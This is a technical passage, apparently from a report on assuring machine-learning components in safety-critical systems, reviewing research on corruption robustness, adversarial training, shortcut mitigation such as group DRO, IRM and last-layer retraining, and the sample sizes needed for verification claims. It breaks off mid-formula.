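Training on the original and repainted pictures together improved the ImageNet-C score from 76.7 to 69.3 (lower is better) and helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which were in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 74.6% but recovered after further training on them. Training on repainted pictures alone reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points and, in a separate set of distortion tests, made the network more vulnerable to blur.

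Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape, because noise and snow disturb an animal's surface more than its outline. Later work gives little support for this explanation, which would have let an assessor measure how much a model relies on shape and predict its performance in many kinds of weather. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that repainting helps because it is a strong form of augmentation, and that the reliance on shape is mostly a by-product.

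Burgert and colleagues also dispute the original measurement. The cat-and-elephant pictures spread the elephant skin over the background as well as the cat, which gave texture an advantage, and the skin also included pieces of outline. When they smoothed texture away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. Repainting still improves results on ImageNet-C, but without a confirmed explanation nobody can say which untested conditions the benefit extends to.

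### Similarity between training and test alterations

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) offers a simpler explanation, that a model copes with a new corruption if some of its training alterations resembled that corruption. Such resemblance is possible even when the exact corruption is barred from training. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph produces an image much like motion blur, and a model trained on such images does well on motion blur without having seen it.

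To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network and recorded the average change each alteration made to the activity of its last hidden layer. They then took the distance between a corruption and the nearest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. They trained models under 512 schemes, one for every subset of nine basic alterations, and tested each on corrupted versions of the small pictures in CIFAR-10. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much from picture to picture.

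If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 found them equally difficult. It got 58.1% of the pictures wrong on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. (These are plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's.)

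| Training method | What it does | Points of error removed on ImageNet-C | Points removed on dissimilar corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment | Combines common alterations chosen by a search | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised ImageNet | Repaints photographs | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise inside square patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | Blends several chains of simple alterations | 8.9 | 5.3 |
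| DeepAugment with AugMix | Also distorts images by way of a network's internal representation | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of corruptions dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps about 60% of its advantage and Patch Gaussian only an eighth. Models whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as larger training sets, showed no consistent loss on the new set, which suggests that it wasn't simply harder. The averages still hide failures on individual corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only 2.4 points on a pattern of dark sparkles.

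Some results from the same experiments are encouraging. In one experiment, training on a mixture of two alterations kept the error on impulse noise low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. Adding many irrelevant alterations did little harm. A team can therefore use a broad list of alterations, which is more likely to include one that resembles a change in the inputs that the team did not foresee.

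All these corruptions were artificial. Mintun and colleagues expect gains to carry over to real weather or a real dirty lens when the artificial corruption resembles the real one, but they didn't test this.

### Adversarial training

With random alterations, the developer chooses what changes. Adversarial training instead searches for the change that hurts the model most and trains on that. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the aim as

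minimise over θ: E [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, x is an image, y is its label and δ is the change to the image. The maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change can cause, and E is the average over images. Without δ, the formula describes ordinary training.

The limit ε has to be small enough for the label to stay correct. A common choice is 8/255 for each colour value, so that a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can move anywhere between 92 and 108. In practice the training loop runs as follows:

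1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
2. Calculate how the loss would change if each colour value rose or fell slightly.
3. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, often about ten.
5. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The program has to repeat the search for every batch, because each adjustment of θ changes which alterations worsen the model's performance. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. The search may also miss the worst alteration, so proving local stability requires other methods.

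### Strong and weak features

Tsipras and colleagues use an example simple enough to calculate by hand to show what this training does to a model. The label y is either +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 400, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of 0.2 in the direction of the label.

A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time. The average of all 400 features also has a mean of 0.2, but its standard deviation is 1/√400 = 0.05, so its mean is four standard deviations above zero. The average therefore has the right sign about 99.997% of the time, and a model trained in the ordinary way will rely on it.

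An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.4 can shift each weak feature against the label, turning its mean from 0.2 to −0.2. Their average is then right about 0.003% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.6 at worst and keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time.

During adversarial training, the weak features nearly always indicate the wrong answer, so the model learns to ignore them. It reaches 95% accuracy under attack, but also only 95% on unaltered inputs, where the ordinary model was almost perfect. More data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the features. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this task, any model with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% under attack, and any model with at least 96% has at most 76%.

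The example arguably assumes its conclusion, because it contains no feature that is both accurate and hard to disturb. Such features presumably exist in photographs, since people recognise road signs accurately and don't notice changes of 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues reply that a model may still depend on fragile features, and will lose accuracy when training removes them. They also found that adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy, mainly when there were few training examples, and most clearly for handwritten digits.

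The strong feature in this example need not be the right one. Suppose it is the metal token that identified the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays, and the weak features are faint changes in lung tissue. Adversarial training would teach the model to rely on the token. At a new hospital, where the token doesn't predict pneumonia, that model would be right half the time, while one that averaged the tissue features would still be right 99.997% of the time. A small change to each pixel can't erase a metal token or a field of grass, so a model's robustness to small changes is no evidence that it avoids this kind of shortcut.

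### What fragile features are, and what robust ones are good for

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, from the same MIT group, showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real photographs contain useful but fragile features too. They altered each CIFAR-10 picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 44% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the imperceptible changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of the chosen class.

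The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images from which a second network learned nothing useful, so at least some of these weaknesses are only faults in one model. Gabriel Goh found that in a variant of the experiment with randomly chosen labels, some of the success came from robust features that had leaked into the images. The original result still holds for some adversarial examples, but not all. For developers, this means a high test score can depend on patterns that people cannot see and have not agreed to rely on.

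Robust features may also help on new tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues further trained ImageNet networks on a dozen other image datasets. Adversarially trained networks were often more accurate on the new task than standard ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. The best ε varied between datasets, so the benefit depended partly on tuning. Utrera and colleagues reported similar gains the same year, especially when the new task had few examples.

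These results are about learning a new task from new labelled examples. A robustness requirement is harder to meet, because the finished model must work in changed conditions without further training.

### The best current results

Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists these as two versions of the step-by-step search described above, an attack that looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose another class, and an attack that alters square patches. A fixed set matters because developers have often overestimated their own defences. On the leaderboard's 2020 list for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has 94.78% accuracy on untouched pictures and 0.00% under attack. One defence published that year scored 93.79%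 and 0.26%.

The leading models have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports results for all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard, the newest of which dates from 2024. It also compares their accuracy on unaltered images with that of ordinarily trained networks. The last column of the table gives the average loss of accuracy across the models that can be compared with an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design.

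| Pictures and limit on the change | Best model, untouched pictures | Best model, under attack | Average cost in ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

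A second average in Bunzel's paper, which includes approximate matches, shows a 17.5-point loss of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100. That figure looks too high, because the paper compares at least the top model with 95.34%, which it elsewhere gives as the ordinary accuracy of that network type on CIFAR-10. The averages in the table also include old models, which lose more accuracy than newer ones. On ImageNet, the mean ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

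Even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies a quarter of the pictures when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A sign detector with the same failure rate could not meet a 95% requirement against a determined attacker and would need other protection.

RobustBench's table lists accuracy, network type and extra data, but not the computation used in training. *Fast is better than free* reduces that computation by taking a single search step for each batch. It scored 43.2% under attack on the 2020 list, compared with 44.0% for the standard multi-step method on a larger network. Both scores are more than 30 points below that of the current top entry.

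*A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that adversarial training can also widen the differences in accuracy between groups of data.

As with noise, protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The models performed below random guessing when each was scored on its worst result across all attacks and strengths. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already broken still helped considerably with ordinary disturbances. Relying on this benefit in a particular product would require a test.

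### What an assessor can ask for

The evidence doesn't justify making any of these methods compulsory. Requiring adversarial training for every model would lower accuracy on unaltered inputs by several points, even in products that no attacker can reach, such as the altitude adviser. Where the hazard analysis includes tampering, the developer should report each slice's accuracy with and without the attack, for both the network and an ordinarily trained version of it.

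A standard can reasonably require a record of every alteration used for augmentation, its range of strengths and how often the training program applied it. Without this record, an assessor can't tell whether a foggy test picture is new to the model or close to something it trained on. Keeping the record takes almost no extra work, because the training program already contains the settings.

The developer should also explain why each alteration matches the operational design domain (ODD) and leaves the label correct. If the ODD includes driving at night, the developer can measure the noise in its own camera after dark and use that range instead of a software package's default. It can also show people the most heavily altered pictures and check that their answers still match the labels. If an ODD condition has no matching alteration and few real pictures, the developer has to fill that gap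 or justify it.

Finally, the standard can require tests on alterations left out of training. Mintun and colleagues recommend using separate, dissimilar sets of alterations for development and for the final test. As with verification data, someone outside the development team should choose the final set and keep it secret.

If the ODD includes fog, the deployed model should train on fog, because leaving out a condition that the product will meet would make the product worse. For this test, the assessor can instead hold back disturbances that the ODD permits but doesn't name, such as insects on the lens or a flickering headlamp. If the team trains a second model without fog, as suggested for the reused truck network, it should also remove from the training data anything that resembles fog, such as alterations that lower the contrast. Otherwise, a good score in fog may show only that the model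 was trained on something very similar.

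## Training a model not to rely on shortcuts

Pasting animals onto random backgrounds breaks the link between cows and grass, but a developer can't always make such pictures. Other methods keep the original training pictures and either change how much each one counts in training or retrain part of the finished model. These methods differ mainly in how much the developer has to know beforehand about a shortcut, such as the grass.

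### Birds on the wrong background

Researchers often compare these methods on Waterbirds, a dataset built with a known shortcut, the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest.

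| Training images | Water background | Land background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

A model that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%) correctly but misclassifies all 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy (the lowest of its accuracies on the four groups) is 0%.

In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups had enough images to measure accuracy. They weight each group by its share of the training set when they report average accuracy. An average of 97% therefore applies to a set in which 95% of birds match their background, as in training.

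With ordinary training, ResNet-50 learned something about birds, but its accuracy fell from 97.0% on average to 63.7% on its worst group.

### Minimising the worst group's error

In ordinary training, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the examples, so the model can get most of them wrong at little cost to the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum:

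minimise over θ: max over groups g of [average loss on the training examples in group g]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Sagawa and colleagues' training program gives each group a weight. After each example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the model in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2. With η = 0.5, one update per group raises the last group's weight from 25% to about 45%.

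The developer must label every training image with its group, so someone has to identify the shortcut before training starts. The finished model doesn't need group labels.

At first, with the usual settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The networks had fitted practically every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the method had almost nothing left to correct.

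Sagawa and colleagues then prevented the networks from memorising the data, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large parameters. With a penalty 10,000 times the usual strength, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a model that can't fit all the data gets the lowest average loss by fitting the smallest groups poorly.

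They also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. This offsets the model's tendency to do worse on new data than in training when a group is small. The change raised the figure to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings brought it to 91.4%, with an average of 93.5%. A standard that only required "group DRO" would guarantee little, because the settings matter as much as the formula.

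A simpler approach is to sample every group equally often. It reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group but did badly on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a shortcut for "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

The developer's guess about the shortcut doesn't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by whether the person wore lipstick, instead of by gender, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% with ordinary training. Lipstick worked because it is closely linked to gender, so a guess unrelated to the real shortcut would not help in this way.

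### Keeping only relations that hold everywhere

To use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a developer only has to keep data from different sources separate, such as photographs from two countries, and doesn't have to name the shortcut. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls each source an environment. If the relation between a feature and the label changes from one environment to another, the model should not rely on that feature.

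They illustrate this with three quantities, which could stand for rainfall (X₁), the level of a river (Y) and the number of flood calls (X₂):

X₁ = random, with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y, the river level. The most accurate formula gives rainfall a weight of 0.09 and calls a weight of 0.91 in an environment where σ² = 10, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95 where σ² = 20. A formula that uses only rainfall, with a weight of 1, is less accurate in both environments, but it keeps working if the calls stop following the river level. If a fault on the telephone line sets X₂, the variable for calls, to a million, the formula for σ² = 10 predicts a river level above 900,000.

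IRM looks for features Φ and a classifier w that together have a low total loss, on condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every environment. This is very hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues propose a practical version:

minimise over Φ: sum over environments e of [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the whole prediction, Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that scales the prediction. If scaling the prediction up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of Rₑ with respect to w is not zero, and training adds a penalty. The developer sets the weight of the penalty with λ.

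Suppose a rule that tells cows from other animals by whether grass is present is right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, while a rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in both. If the grass rule is always 85% confident, it is overconfident in the first country and underconfident in the second, whereas a shape rule that is always 75% confident matches its accuracy in both. With the usual logarithmic loss, the two countries' losses add up to 0.85 for grass and 1.12 for shape, and the penalty adds 0.015 × λ to the grass rule only. Training therefore selects the grass rule when λ = 10, where the totals are 1.00 for grass and 1.12 for shape, and the shape rule when λ = 100, where the grass total rises to 2.35.

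The method therefore works here only if the developer chooses a large λ. A developer who chose λ by testing on held-back data from the same two countries would pick a small one, because the grass rule scores higher on that data.

### Too few environments

Even with a well-chosen λ, a few environments may not be enough to expose a shortcut. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the main guarantee for IRM covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. Each environment adds one condition the model must satisfy, so if there are many more features than environments, many combinations of unreliable features can satisfy all the conditions.

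For example, suppose a bird classifier could use two background features, blueness and flatness. The table gives each feature's average score for waterbirds. Landbirds have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the spread around the averages is the same everywhere.

| Place | Blueness | Flatness | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training reserve A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training reserve B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
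| New reserve | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Each feature changes between the two training reserves, but their sum predicts the bird equally well in both, so IRM does not rule it out. In the new reserve, the sum usually predicts the wrong bird. A third training reserve where both features averaged 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 2 there and no other combination of the two features is both useful and stable in all three reserves.

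Rosenfeld and colleagues generalised this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). They proved that, for a linear model of this kind, IRM is sure to discard the unreliable features only if there are more environments than such features. A developer with X-rays from three hospitals or videos from five cities can't count on IRM to do this, because images may well contain more than five features that vary from place to place.

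*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version can also miss natural invariances, even in simple problems, and can generalise worse than ordinary training. This version's results can also depend heavily on which examples are in the sample.

### Retraining only the last layer

The image classifier ResNet-50 turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. Its last layer scores each class by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. If a bird classifier of this kind relies on the background as a shortcut, either the list contains too little information about the bird, or the last layer gives the background too much weight.

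In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in the share of birds shown on matching backgrounds. They tested each network on birds with ordinary backgrounds and on the same birds on plain grey backgrounds.

| Training birds on a matching background | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
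| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network had never trained on a bird on a mismatched background, yet it recognised birds on grey about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had learned useful features of birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background when one was present.

The remedy is to keep the rest of the network fixed and fit new weights for the last layer. If φ(x) is the list of numbers for picture x, the program solves

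minimise over v and b: average loss of (v · φ(x) + b) on balanced data + λ × (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

where v holds the new weights and b is a constant. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. To balance the data, Kirichenko and colleagues kept every image in the smallest group and drew equally many at random from each of the others. They did this ten times and averaged the resulting weights. The computation takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for a dataset the size of ImageNet, and only the images in the balanced set need group labels.

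### Comparing the results on Waterbirds

| Method | Images with group labels used to fit the model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | None | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling (Sagawa and colleagues) | All training images | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | All training images | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | 98.1% | 74.9% |
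| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A balanced held-out set | 94.2% | 92.9% |

IRM is missing because its paper came out a few months before Waterbirds. The two teams' results for ordinary training differ by 11 points on the worst group, although both used ResNet-50 on the same data, so it is safer to compare each method with its own team's baseline. Against those baselines, group DRO gained 28 points and last-layer retraining gained 18.

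Last-layer retraining also used more rare examples. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained on the validation set, which contains more than a hundred waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues used the validation set only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues sensibly argue that a developer who has such data should train on it, but part of the gain may come from these extra examples.

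Both methods lower average accuracy by between three and four points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut fails in use. If an ordinary model is right on 99% of matched birds and 64% of mismatched ones, and a retrained model is right on 93% of both, the ordinary model makes fewer errors overall as long as fewer than about 17% of birds are mismatched. It may still be the wrong choice for a safety-critical product, because its errors cluster whenever the mismatch lasts, as in the run of missed frames on pale concrete.

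### When the useful features are missing

Last-layer retraining can only use features that the network already computes. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds.

To test networks without this advantage, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on stacked pictures. The shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of the training pictures, retraining the last layer recovered the harder feature almost as well as training a network on that feature alone. When the digit always agreed, retraining still worked well if the bottom half showed clothes or other digits, but not if it showed cars and trucks. So a few training examples that contradict the shortcut can make a large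 difference.

Retraining the last layer also did little to change a network's reliance on texture. In the test with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, retraining on repainted photographs raised the share of answers based on shape from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% when the whole network was trained on them. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on original and repainted photographs together, accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C rose by 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 points from training the whole network on the same mixture. On MultiNLI, last-layer retraining reached 74.7% accuracy on the worst group, three points below group DRO.

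A developer can use the method as a quick diagnostic test. If fitting a new last layer to balanced data fixes the model's performance on the worst group, the network had already learned the features it needed. If it doesn't, the team probably needs to retrain the whole network on data with more counterexamples, or add a sensor that supplies the missing information.

### When nobody tells the model what the shortcut is

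The Waterbirds results depend on somebody having identified the background as a problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested what happens when the training program is told only where each picture came from. Its testbed, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. For each hidden domain, they tried 14 algorithms, including ordinary training, with 20 random choices of settings per algorithm. They repeated the entire study three times, training 58,000 models in all.

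They also compared three ways of choosing the settings: by accuracy on held-back pictures from the training domains, on each training domain left out in turn, and on the hidden domain itself. A developer could not use the third in practice, because it requires data from the new conditions.

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-back pictures from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 66.6% on the hidden domains, IRM 65.4% and group DRO 64.8%. The best algorithm, CORAL, which makes the features from different domains statistically similar, averaged 67.5%. They concluded that no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one point under the same conditions. In their table, however, CORAL led by 1.8 points when they chose the settings by leaving out a training domain, though they report that no improvement was statistically significant. Replacing ResNet-18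 with the larger ResNet-50 helped more than any algorithm, adding 3.7 points to ordinary training.

This is consistent with the Waterbirds results because the groups for group DRO in DomainBed are the domains, not combinations of label and background. If every training domain contains the same shortcut, giving more weight to the worst domain won't remove it. Together, the results suggest that these methods help a great deal when a developer can name the shortcut, but much less when the developer knows only the source of the data.

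Results on Colored MNIST, one of the datasets, also confirm that λ is difficult to choose. The dataset consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 52.0% and ordinary training 51.5%. With settings chosen on the hidden domain, they scored 67.7% and 57.8%. IRM could do better, but finding the right settings required data from the hidden domain.

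Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that a negative result holds only for the setting tested. They also acknowledge that most of their datasets are unrealistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect cartoons. They suggest X-rays from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests. Ordinary training did not do well in absolute terms either. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from different locations, models trained this way classified only 46% correctly.

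*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that DomainBed's published code and random seeds don't reproduce the published results, because they generate different settings. This makes the exact figures harder to check, but it isn't evidence that another algorithm would have performed best. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, examined whether an established theory explains why ordinary training does comparatively well. According to the theory, the error in a new domain is at most the error in the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. They found that the theory doesn't provide a tight explanation, so an assessor can't rely on this calculation to predict performance in a new city.

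### Finding shortcuts from the model's mistakes

Some methods try to find the neglected group automatically. Just Train Twice trains one model normally, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely members of the rare groups, and then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds without any group labels on the training images.

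But the developer still needs group labels to choose the settings. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this field use them for this, even methods that don't use them to fit the model. Researchers have since tried to reduce this need. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues (2023) retrain the last layer on randomly withheld training images, giving more weight to those with a high loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need group labels.

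Methods based on mistakes have two weaknesses. First, a wrongly labelled picture also looks like a mistake. If 2% of the 4,795 Waterbirds labels were wrong, there would be 96 mislabelled pictures and only 240 mismatched birds, and training would give extra weight to both. Second, if the shortcut is right on every training picture, a model that relies on it makes no mistakes to learn from. Ordinary training also did worst in this case, with 38.4% on mismatched birds.

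### What to ask the developer for

An assessor should start by asking for a list of candidate shortcuts and the reason for suspecting each one. The conditions recorded for each picture are a good source of candidates. The developer can also cover the object of interest and train a small model on what remains. On Waterbirds, a model given only the background would be right 95% of the time, compared with 77% for one that always predicted "landbird". That difference is large enough to put the background on the list.

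For each candidate shortcut, the developer should report accuracy for every combination of label and shortcut. In the stop-sign example, where a painted stop line was a possible shortcut, the report would give the share of signs detected on roads with and without a line, and the rate of false detections where there is a line but no sign.

The test should reverse the shortcut, not just remove it, because a model that depends on the shortcut can still pass when it is removed. In the grey-background experiment, a network classified 94% of birds correctly against grey, but only 38.4% of its worst group when the background pointed to the wrong answer. A model that uses only the background would score 95% on data like the training set, 50% if the backgrounds were random and 0% if they were all reversed, while a model that uses only the bird would score about the same on all three.

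If the developer has retrained the last layer, the assessor needs new results for every slice, because retraining can reduce accuracy where the original model did well. The balanced images used for retraining can't also serve as verification data. Reversed cases may be so rare that the team has to make them by cutting and pasting, as Sagawa and colleagues did. However, a model may respond to the pasted edges as well as to the background, so the verification data should include some real photographs of reversed cases, even if the team has to stage them.

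## How much testing supports a claim, and what mathematical proof adds

After a team has trained a model and looked for shortcuts, other people have to verify that it meets its requirements. This is the fifth stage of AMLAS, and it has to include inputs that played no part in the model's development. The verifiers can run the model on test images, which supports a claim about how often it fails, or they can try to prove mathematically that it has a certain property. A proof can rule out failure, but only within a defined set of inputs, which for image models is still very small.

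### Hard cases and extremes

Paterson and colleagues look for hard but realistic cases for the stop-sign detector by adding images at the extremes of each range in the robustness requirement, such as the heaviest rain and the thickest fog. They also add combinations of conditions that have caused difficulty for human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles.

Testing the extremes is enough if the model gets steadily worse along the range, which is plausible for rain and fog. It is less plausible for glare, because the sun could cause more errors at 30 degrees from the sign than at 0 or 60. Testers therefore need images from the middle of such ranges too.

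Besides presenting good test scores, the team has to argue that the testers were independent, that the data are suitable for checking what the requirement was meant to achieve, and that the test computer resembles the one in the vehicle. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the detector with one software library and install it with a lighter one, which stores the network's weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues would rerun the verification on the vehicle's hardware in case the change has made the detector worse.

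Hand-picked hard cases can show that a model fails, but they don't give its failure rate on the road. Suppose half the verification images are hard, and the model gets 90% of those and 99% of the others right. Its pooled score is 94.5%, but if hard cases make up 5% of what the car encounters, its accuracy on the road is about 98.6%. To support an accuracy figure for one slice of the data, testers should define the slice first and then draw images from it at random.

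### How many samples a claim needs

Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of the inputs in a slice. The probability that it is right on all of n independent samples is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. If the model passes all 59, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it is right on at least 95% of inputs in the slice, because a worse model would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

For a maximum failure rate p, the number of samples without a failure is

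n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| At least 95% correct | 59 samples |
| Failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 samples |
| Failure rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour | About 3 × 10⁸ hours |

The target for the lane-centring car is 10⁻⁸ an hour. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 34 years to supply the evidence, and an update to the model could force the team to start again. Road tests alone can't support such a claim, so the team has to combine test results for each component with an argument about how the components fail together. That argument also needs its own evidence.

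A test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. Testers can allow a few failures if they use more samples and fix both numbers in advance.

| Failures allowed | Samples needed for "at least 95% correct" | Chance that a 99% correct model passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

All four tests give the same protection against accepting a model that is less than 95% correct. The larger tests mainly make a good model less likely to fail by bad luck, which gives its developer a reason to pay for them.

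The stop-sign requirement has 1,728 slices, so testing each one with 59 images takes 101,952 images. These tests support the claim only for each slice separately. If the detector were exactly 95% correct on every slice, about 84 slices would pass with no failures, and the results would not show that those passes were due to chance.

To make the claim for all slices at once, testers can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of slices. Each slice is then allowed about a 0.003% chance of error and needs 204 images without a failure, or 352,512 in total. A detector that was 99% correct in every slice would make about 3,500 errors on that many images, so in practice the test would have to allow some failures and use more images. Few teams could photograph that many stop signs in the right weather. They can exclude impossible combinations, merge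 similar ones or test only the most dangerous slices to this standard, but the safety case should then claim only what the remaining samples support.

### Frames, signs and journeys

All these figures assume independent samples. The car takes about 58 video frames of each stop sign, and these are not independent because they show the same sign in the same light.

Suppose a detector misses one in ten signs every time they appear and always finds the rest, so it is right on 90% of frames. If testers use 59 frames of a single sign, the detector has a 90% chance of passing with no misses. If they use one frame from each of 59 signs, that chance falls to about 1 in 500.

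Statisticians estimate how much independent evidence a set of related samples contains with the formula

effective samples = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

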